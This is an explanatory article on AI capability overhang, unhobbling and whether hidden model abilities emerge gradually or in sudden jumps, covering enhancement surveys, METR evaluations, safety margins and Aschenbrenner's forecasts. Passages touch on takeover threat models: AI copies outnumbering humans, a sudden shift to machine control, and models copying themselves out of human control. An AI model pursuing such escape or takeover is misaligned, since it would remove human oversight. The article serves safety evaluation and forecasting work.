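# Unhobbling and capability overhang: whether hidden AI capabilities emerge steadily or suddenly

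## What overhang, unhobbling and a sudden jump mean

A capability overhang is the gap between what an AI model could do, with the best techniques that exist or that someone will soon find, and what people see it do. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the name "unhobbling" to removing obvious limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Both ideas start from the observation that fairly cheap changes can make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much more capable after the expensive part of its training is over. Some forecasters expect a long run of modest improvements, which would keep progress steady and fairly predictable. Others worry that somebody will find one missing piece that makes models much more capable all at once.

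### How a model comes to have abilities it does not show

Developers build a language model in stages. First they train it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, given the words so far. The training program repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model. This first stage has usually taken most of the computation used to build the model.

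A model has to learn more than grammar to predict text well, because the next line of a physics solution depends on physics and the next line of a program depends on what the program does. But a base model produces likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a question may be far from the best answer the model could give. Given an exam question, it may write a second exam question, because that is what usually comes next on an exam paper. It may also write a mediocre answer, because the web has many of those, when it would have written a better one if the prompt had introduced the text as an expert's solution. A latent capability is an ability like this, which the model does not show by default but which the right prompt, tool or light further training would bring out.

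An enhancement is any technique that people apply after a model's initial training to improve what it can do. Some enhancements change the weights. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples; in reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs. Other enhancements, such as better prompts, tools like search engines, and scaffolds, leave the weights unchanged. A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Prompts provide the clearest evidence of latent capability. If a new prompt turns failure into success without changing the weights, the model could already do the task. The evidence from tools is less clear, because a calculator does the arithmetic itself and the model's only latent capability was using the calculator.

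It is even less clear whether fine-tuning releases capabilities a model already has or adds new ones. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 321*, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described how Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca. They took a small base model from Meta, paid OpenAI about $500 for sample instructions and answers written by one of its much larger models, and spent about $100 on fine-tuning. In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Training that cost $100 cannot have taught a model English, or much about the world, so most of what Alpaca displayed must have come from Meta's original training. Yet Clark called its resemblance to the OpenAI model superficial and suspected that Alpaca owed its success to imitating a far more expensive model. On that view, fine-tuning added some capability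 as well as releasing what was already there.

### What "overhang" has referred to

"Overhang" first referred to hardware. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea in 2012, and *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes it briefly. If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, the world will already be full of cheap computers that can run those algorithms when somebody finds them. People could copy the AI across those machines until AIs outnumbered humans, and each copy might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed this "computing overhang" and self-improvement by AI systems as two things that could make the transition from human to machine control sudden.

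*Hardware overhang*, a 2018 definition from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also describes the opposite case. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be expensive and rare for a while. So the size of a hardware overhang depends on whether the software or affordable hardware arrives first.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) widened the idea. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the fourth chapter, gives the equation he used. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of getting further improvement from that effort. Anything that has built up unused lowers recalcitrance. This includes spare hardware and also content, since an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole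 internet. Bostrom also allowed that recalcitrance could be very low if a single last insight arrived when everything else was ready, which is the closest earlier version of the worry about one missing piece. A member of the reading group objected to the content example, asking why an AI would reach human-level intelligence without already having read most of the internet. Language models have borne that objection out, since developers started by training them on text from the internet.

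Unspent money can also create an overhang. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), written when OpenAI released GPT-3, defined an overhang as having long had the ability to build transformative AI without anyone realising it. Jones estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. A company could spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger as soon as its executives believed in it. Jones expected projects of that size within months. Nine months later nobody had announced one, and Jones had come to think the post too shrill. Companies did eventually spend the money, but over years.

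By 2023 people used the term in so many ways that a post on the forum LessWrong, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, asked them to stop using it or define it every time. When the author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim has no meaning unless one specifies how good the methods are. The author suggested defining the term as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One reader listed seven other uses in reply, including the chance that a small group far from the leading laboratories makes the breakthrough, and the difference between the computation needed to train an AI and the much smaller amount needed to run it.

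The most useful reply distinguished between compute overhang before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area. There is a compute overhang before AGI if somebody could invent an algorithm that reaches AGI before training runs have grown to the largest size attainable. That might need a new insight, or only an obvious variation on current methods. A compute overhang after AGI is the room left for improvement once the first AGI exists. The commenter first described this as a gap in computation, then corrected it to a gap in intelligence, meaning how much smarter a system the same training computation would yield with a better design. Bostrom discussed what happens after human-level AI, while much of the later debate concerns the years before it, and people who didn't notice the difference misunderstood each other.

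Clark, also writing in March 2023, located the overhang in the model itself. GPT-4 had "a capability overhang", Clark wrote, as GPT-3 had before it, because it had made large gains on hard tests, could take images as input and could handle much longer texts than its predecessors. In Clark's view, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what they were releasing, and nobody could know the full range of harmful uses. Clark called the applications of the day "the comparatively dumb ones" and wrote that users would find the clever ones over months and years by "collective discovery". Clark therefore expected a large stock of hidden abilities to emerge gradually.

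Since late 2025 OpenAI has used the same phrase for something else again, the adoption gap between what AI tools can already do and how people use them. The senses differ in what lies idle and in what would set it free:

| Sense | What lies idle | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Computers able to run many copies of an AI | The software for a powerful AI |
| Unspent investment | Money and chips for much larger training runs | Companies deciding that scaling will pay |
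| Compute overhang before AGI | Room to scale up training runs | An algorithm that reaches AGI within that room |
| Compute overhang after AGI | Intelligence that the same training computation could yield | Better designs, which AI may help to find |
| Capability overhang | Abilities in a model that already exists | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, light further training |
| Adoption gap | Abilities that AI tools already offer | People changing how they work |

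Unlike other kinds of overhang, a capability overhang can be released without waiting for a new base model or data centre, because the model is already running on somebody's servers.

### How to measure a sudden jump

"Sudden" needs a definition too, or any piece of news will qualify. The most developed one comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history that the group last substantially updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once:

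jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more a substantial discontinuity, and one of a hundred years or more a large one.

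When growth is exponential, we can measure a jump by counting doublings. If a score has doubled every year and a new system scores eight times as high as the one from a year earlier, it has made three years of progress in one. The jump is therefore two years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the rest requires judgment. A researcher has to decide whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, and where it began. These choices can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, a jump of around 400 years if ship size was expected to grow exponentially. But Royal Navy ships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, and measured against that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years. To keep noise out of the headline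 results, the researchers called a jump "robust" only if it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of a hundred years or more. Grace (2020) counted ten events in history that were both large and robust, among them the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. On average, large robust jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend. These figures are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate, because the group looked for trends that people suspected of containing jumps.

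Whether a development counts as a sudden jump depends as much on the measure used as on the curve fitted to past progress. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but it's unclear whether they made explosions any cheaper. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a long letter.

Two of the trends came from AI, and neither jumped by ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 victory in an image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the earlier contest results, which covered just two years. This is weaker evidence for smooth progress in AI than it looks, because a ten-year threshold suits slower fields, such as the building of bridges and cathedrals. In a field where some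 quantity doubles every year, ten years of progress is a factor of a thousand, and a three-year jump, which AI Impacts would not record, is a factor of eight. For AI it makes more sense to keep measuring jumps in years of progress but drop the ten-year threshold.

### Four things that people call a jump

If the quantity that rose from 600 to 800 then resumes its old pace, to 802 and 804, the new machine has caused a level shift, meaning the line is higher than before but climbs no faster. If there is no jump at 600 but growth speeds up from 2 a year to 10, the machine has caused a slope change. After five years, the quantity with the slope change has reached only 650, far below the 800 of the level shift, but it overtakes the level shift after about 25 years.

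Sparse data can make a faster trend and a sudden jump hard to tell apart. Someone who checked the faster trend only once, after those five years, would record a 20-year jump even though none had occurred. AI Impacts therefore does not treat a single surprising point as a faster trend, and starts a new trend line only at the third such point.

History has examples of both jumps and changes of pace. Egyptian pyramid builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and the record then stood for nearly four thousand years. The printing press caused no obvious jump in the number of books produced in Western Europe, but the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Jumps and changes of pace often occur together. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, by 140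 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had changed pace sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

Usefulness can rise suddenly even while the underlying technology improves smoothly. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year after year from 1903, but they could not speed up Atlantic crossings until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, and crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing speed jumped by centuries' worth of progress, though aviation had made no comparable leap that year.

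Finally, whether a jump is surprising depends on what observers expected. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, so the first of the new ceramics astonished them in 1986, and its discovery won a Nobel Prize. Yet it wasn't far above the existing temperature trend. The big jump came a year later, from a related material, when the shock had already passed. Jumps can also be predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel at enormous speed to cross an ocean, so anyone tracking rocket progress in the early 1950s could have foreseen that the record speed for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap once rockets could go that far. A sudden change is also different from a fast one. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out in its textbook that rapid progress can follow a smooth, predictable curve, while slow progress can come in unexpected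 jumps.

The quantity to watch for a capability overhang is the best performance anyone has got out of a model by a given date. Suppose a trained model has a hidden hundredfold improvement on a measure that has been doubling every year, which is a little over six and a half years of progress at that pace. If ten enhancements each contribute a factor of about 1.6, and developers find one every eight months, performance stays on trend. If one enhancement releases the whole improvement within a month of the last record, performance jumps ahead by about six and a half years of progress. The latent capability is the same in both cases, so whether there is a jump may depend on how the hidden gains are divided among enhancements, or on how soon people find and use each enhancement after it becomes possible.

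## The case for steady accumulation of many enhancements

The fullest statement of the steady view is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023), a review of published research on enhancements that estimates how much extra training computation would match the gain from each. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Adding an enhancement to a model typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did. The authors predicted that researchers would keep finding more enhancements and combining them in new ways.

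On this view, latent capability emerges gradually because many people keep finding cheap ways to elicit it. The survey is now dated, since most of its examples use GPT-3 or models of that generation and it appeared before the first reasoning models. But it introduced the unit people still use to compare enhancements.

### Converting gains into training computation

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be much harder to get than ten extra points on a reading test, so raw scores are a poor way to compare enhancements. Davidson and colleagues converted the scores into a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps:

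1. Train a model with an amount of computation C, using it as efficiently as possible, and measure the model's performance, p.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same C, and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In the paper's illustration, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. To use invented scores, suppose a model trained with compute C gets 40% on a test, and the enhancement raises its score to 50%. Without the enhancement, developers would need to train with 5C to reach 50%. The gain is therefore 5C ÷ C = 5, meaning the enhancement improves the score as much as using five times the training compute would.

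Following these steps properly means training several expensive models. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other people's results, looking for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights generated 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the most promising one. Together they beat a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. The gain from the verifier is therefore more than 26-fold, but nobody knows how much more because there was no larger model to compare it with.

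Where they found no such pair, they fitted a curve. OpenAI researchers had improved a verifier by having people check every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the test score by about 8 points. Using 200 times as much training computation had raised the score on the same test by 20 points. If multiplying computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training computation.

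### What the survey found

The authors sorted enhancements into five families: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Solution-choice enhancements generate several answers and select one, while data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning. These are some of the results, with the one-time cost of fine-tuning and the effect on the cost of each answer:

| Enhancement | Family | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Cost per answer (multiple of the original) |
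|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: a calculator, search engine and three other tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning | Prompting | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 |
| LATS: an agent that explores many courses of action | Scaffolding | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
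| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 on general science tests; over 67 on hard mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | Data | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tests | About 0.3% | 1 |

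Davidson and colleagues put the cost of the computation for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so an enhancement that uses 0.1% as much computation would cost about $50,000. A university group or a small company could afford that, though it would also have to pay its staff and sometimes buy a lot of human labour. The step-by-step verifier, for example, used almost no computation but needed 800,000 human judgments. Some enhancements also move the cost from training to use. Paying 200 times as much per answer is acceptable for one important problem but unaffordable for a chatbot with millions of users.

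InstructGPT's 3,900 is the most striking figure and the least reliable. It multiplies two lower bounds, a factor of 30 from fine-tuning on human examples and a factor of 130 from training on human preferences. The gain was measured by how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is almost exactly what the second stage of training optimised. On three other language tests the gain was over 130, and on many it was zero. InstructGPT was a large improvement in one respect, but it was far from equivalent to a model trained with 3,900 times the computation.

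### From many gains to a smooth line

Suppose enhancements with gains g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on all work together, and each keeps its full effect. The total gain G is their product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log G = log g₁ + log g₂ + log g₃ + …

If each term is small compared with the total, and new terms arrive at fairly regular intervals, the sum climbs in small steps and looks like a straight line on a chart measured in orders of magnitude. This steadiness doesn't require the people making the discoveries to coordinate.

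The survey offers some support for this. New enhancements often built on older ones or replaced them. Several teams improved on chain-of-thought prompting, checking each step worked better than checking final answers, and LATS outperformed three earlier agents. Larger models often gained more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, so each new generation of models should make further enhancements possible. However, Davidson and colleagues suspected that a few techniques were one-time gains. For example, once a model can produce fifty answers and submit the most common, there may not be a much better way to choose among them.

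AlphaCode is a system for programming contests whose developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion weights. The share of problems solved began at 6.7% and then went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Together the techniques improved the score about as much as a sixfold increase in training computation would have. Three of the six slightly lowered the score when added, and two accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Progress that looks smooth over several years can be quite uneven from one technique to the next.

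The formula also assumes that enhancements keep their full effect when combined, which is the weakest part of the argument. Multiplying the gains for just Toolformer, chain of thought and the verifier gives 20 × 9 × 26, or 4,680. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5, so a gain of 4,680 would equal more than three such increases. That is implausible for a calculator, a prompt and a verifier. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from enhancements aimed at the same task, but had too little data to say how quickly the returns diminish.

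### Where the unit misleads

A compute-equivalent gain can be large because an enhancement helps a lot or because extra training helps very little. If an enhancement adds 10 points to a test score, and ten times the training computation would also have added 10, the gain is 10. On a test where ten times the computation adds only 2 points, the same 10-point improvement is a gain of 100,000. Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the hard mathematics results in their survey and estimated a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning on cleaned papers plus a vote among many answers. They called some of the resulting estimates implausibly high.

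The estimated gain also depends on which larger model is used for comparison. The figure of 9 for chain of thought came from a family of Google models whose largest member had been trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling look less effective than it was. Data from better-trained models gave gains of between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, the calculation failed because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Published results also favour enhancements, since researchers tend to report the tests on which their own technique does well. So although many of the figures are lower bounds for a particular test, they may still be too high for an ordinary task.

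The gain is harder to define for agents. A bare language model can't browse the web however much computation goes into its training, so no value of C′ exists and the gain is undefined. The survey gives no figure for several scaffolds because suitable data weren't available, although these are the enhancements most likely to let a model do something new.

A gain may also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements to the initial training, replaces the single number with a function f(C), where the better method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the older method's performance with compute C. If f rises with C, the same two methods will show a bigger gain each time developers train a bigger model. Rising gains then partly reflect larger models, and someone could mistake them for new discoveries.

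### METR's direct measurement

Measuring success on a fixed set of tasks avoids most of these problems. In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a study of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. METR tested the agents on 195 tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game, answering difficult science questions using a browser, and estimating quantities from general knowledge.

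The researchers first kept the scaffold simple and varied the model. The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training of the same base model, succeeded on 30%. The researchers then kept that version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Success rose from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

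OpenAI's later training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold. METR's own work took considerable effort and yielded perhaps a third of that improvement. The researchers tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically better.

That moderately supports the steady view, because it suggests that developers make the large, easy gains before release and leave smaller ones for everyone else. But the 25 points may overstate OpenAI's gains, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. The 8 points may understate what was possible, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's commercial service and left many obvious techniques untried. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so an evaluator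 can also make a model less capable by accident. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

### Trying to draw the trend

In 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They tried to estimate the rate of these gains in order to forecast how much more dangerous a stolen or openly released model would become as people found new ways to enhance it. They took most of their 19 enhancements from the 2023 survey, ordered them by date, and reduced each gain to a guess about an "average task". For instance, teaching a model to browse the web gave a gain of about 20 on question answering but less on other tasks, so they entered 8.

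Next they had to combine the gains. They ranked the five families from most to least valuable, counted the best in full, and gave each of the others a smaller exponent than the one before:

G = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.22 × C₄^0.13

The exponents are successive powers of 0.6, which represents how well enhancements combine. At 1 they would multiply fully, and at 0 only the best family would count. The paper describes 0.6 as an arbitrary choice. It gave a trend of about one order of magnitude a year, while other values the paper treats as defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, gave trends of 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year.

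The combined gain depends heavily on this guess. By late 2023, the five families in their table stood at 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. From these, the formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000 with 0.6, about 1,200 with 0.3, and about 2.4 million with 0.8.

On a test that requires piecing together facts from several documents, the LATS agent alone had an estimated gain of 400, and a simpler method called ReAct had a gain of 4. The researchers expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but together the two had a gain of about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 you get by multiplying their separate gains. The benefits of these two enhancements therefore multiplied in full, at least on this test and with very rough estimates.

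Lifland and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments, especially on how enhancements combine, a question on which they found surprisingly little published research. They also doubted that any trend for a single model could continue indefinitely. No prompt or scaffold will make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They came to think that compute-equivalent gain was such a flawed measure over long periods that future work should mostly track performance directly.

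Their straight line is weak evidence for steadiness in any case, because a line fitted to points has a slope whether the points rise smoothly or in leaps. Other estimates of the rate are no firmer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that enhancements add a further factor of 3 a year, or half an order of magnitude. It also notes that nearly all the enhancements behind such figures date from 2022 and 2023, so the record is short for inferring a steady trend.

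### Scaffolds since 2024

More recent evidence mainly covers scaffolds, and it shows that the gain from them has varied over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers, on a test of real software repairs. The better scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised average success by almost 40%. The gap has since begun to close. The institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the test was becoming too easy, or scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the newest models.

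METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two best-known commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so the two were about even. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Both companies had tuned these products to their own models, but for work alongside a person, and the tests didn't include one. GPT-5 running in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

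The choice of scaffold can affect cost much more than accuracy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models under different scaffolds in 2026 and found cases where switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. On one test of general assistance, the same switch helped some models and hurt others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also from 2026, reports that a given model's success rate on programming tasks differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the amount of text it processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

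A decent scaffold clearly beats a bad one, but once a strong model has a decent scaffold, a more elaborate one may add little. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to say whether scaffolds were still improving. If gains from scaffolds are levelling off, overall progress can stay steady only if other enhancements make up the difference, and the same applies each time gains from another kind of enhancement level off.

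### Leaving room for later enhancements

Davidson and colleagues concluded that a safety test gives a lower bound on what a model will be able to do later, whatever the exact rate, because it measures the model only with the enhancements its testers used. They recommended testing with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and considered the threshold reached once the model passed half the tasks.

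The size of the buffer depends on how fast enhancements accumulate. If they add one order of magnitude a year and testers repeat their tests every six months, the buffer has to cover a factor of about 3. At the lowest of SaferAI's rates it has to cover a factor of 2, and at the highest more than 6. A single enhancement worth a factor of 100 would exceed all of these buffers.

METR (2024) proposed a way to estimate part of the margin without first building every enhancement. Testers sort a model's failures by how easy they are to fix. If the model refuses a task, or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of time, a little fine-tuning would probably fix the problem, so the testers repair it or count the attempt as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, and earlier attempts to fix such errors didn't work, the failure counts. The testers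 then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

The idea has since entered European regulation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, to allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do. They must explain the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the techniques they plan to use on the model over the next six months. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate"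 but gives no number. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later.

In 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create a serious risk of AI automating AI research or copying itself out of human control. Later that year it tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. METR judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical change to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. The GPT-5 conclusion covered only incremental development, so a new kind of training or a sudden unlocking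 of hidden capabilities would have required a new assessment.

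## The 2024 forecast that chatbots would become agents

The best-known forecast about enhancements appeared in June 2024, six months after the survey by Davidson and colleagues and three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He based part of the forecast on existing trends in computing power and algorithms. The rest concerned unhobbling, which he expected to turn chatbots into agents that could work alone on a project for weeks. The essay can fairly be cited in support of either steady progress or a sudden jump.

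### Counting orders of magnitude

The argument is in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, and the method is to count orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For about fifteen years, the computation that developers used to train leading AI systems had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, which means it roughly tripled every year. Algorithmic efficiency, the saving in computation from better training methods, had grown at about the same rate. The best data on efficiency came from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and there was a similar but less certain estimate for language models. Together, computation and efficiency give:

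growth in effective compute = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 OOM a year

Aschenbrenner estimated that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training computation rose by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and efficiency by 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He compared the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and therefore another change in ability of about the same size.

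Unhobbling was his third source of progress and, he wrote, "the hardest to quantify". He asked readers to imagine answering a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind. Until recently, people had made language models answer this way, and letting them write out the steps first was a small change with a large effect. The survey by Davidson and colleagues also includes two of his examples, chain of thought and training on human preferences, with similar gains. The table lists his other examples, which do not all measure the same thing. Amounts of text are given in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models read and write.

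| Enhancement | Evidence of the gain |
|---|---|
| Scaffolds | GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real software problems alone, and 14–23% inside an agent called Devin |
| Tools | ChatGPT could browse the web and run code (no figure) |
| Longer context, the text a model can take into account at once | From about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Further training of a released model | GPT-4 went from about 50% to 72% on competition mathematics |

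He also cited the survey itself and METR's tests of GPT-4 agents. He concluded from all this that unhobbling had contributed gains at least roughly as large as those from the other two sources.

### The three missing abilities

Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory, could use only a few tools, mostly answered without first reasoning through the problem, and had no information about the user's company. He expected three developments to fix this.

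One was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read any of the company's documents, messages or code. A new employee becomes useful after a month of learning these things, and he thought a model with a very long context might get the same benefit from reading them all at once.

Another missing ability was long reasoning. Most valuable intellectual work takes hours, days or months, and involves planning, testing and correcting mistakes. Models could only do short tasks, and they went off course or got stuck when left to write at length.

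The last was using a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and working with ordinary programs. He thought this was perhaps the most straightforward of the three and expected models that could process images to learn it soon.

Together these would produce what he called a drop-in remote worker, an agent that joins a company, messages its colleagues and finishes large projects on its own. He thought this would probably take a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better". This is a strong claim about capability overhang, because it implies that enhancements would supply most of what a chatbot needed to become a remote worker.

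### How much longer thinking might be worth

Aschenbrenner put a number on only one of the three. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, and then converted the length of a model's reasoning into human working time:

| Tokens of reasoning | Equivalent human effort | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
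| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

At that rate, a working week comes to 240,000 tokens and ten weeks to 2.4 million. He called the gap between hundreds and millions of tokens a "test-time compute overhang", because the model existed and more computation was available, but the model couldn't use it well. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to notice errors, make plans and search for solutions.

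To estimate what this would be worth, he borrowed a result from a board game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Jones could therefore spend computation on training the network or on looking further ahead during a game. On a nine-by-nine board, a network with 10 times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the computation during play to do equally well. A factor of 15 is about 1.2 OOMs, so 1.2 OOMs of thinking could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models behaved in the same way, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth

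4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs of training

Aschenbrenner rounded this to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and compared it to the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. With effective compute growing by 1 OOM a year, this is about three years of progress. The gain could arrive in a single jump, or add about 0.75 OOMs a year if developers released it evenly over four years.

The estimate is shaky. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, only 2.7 OOMs, so a conclusion about 4 OOMs goes well beyond the data. For any one network, the benefit of more search followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. A Hex program also has the exact rules and a search procedure that turns extra computation into better moves. GPT-4 had nothing comparable, and developers still had to find a way for it to make good use of extra computation. Aschenbrenner admitted in a footnote that this would require "a new kind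 of training".

Jones also looked for sudden spikes in performance, which might have shown that a network had learned some key insight, and found none. Performance rose smoothly with computation, though Jones warned that this might be peculiar to Hex. But a smooth relationship between computation and performance doesn't guarantee smooth progress over time. If a new training method lets a model go from hundreds of useful tokens to millions within a month, all the gains along that smooth curve can arrive in that month.

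### Straight lines and step-changes

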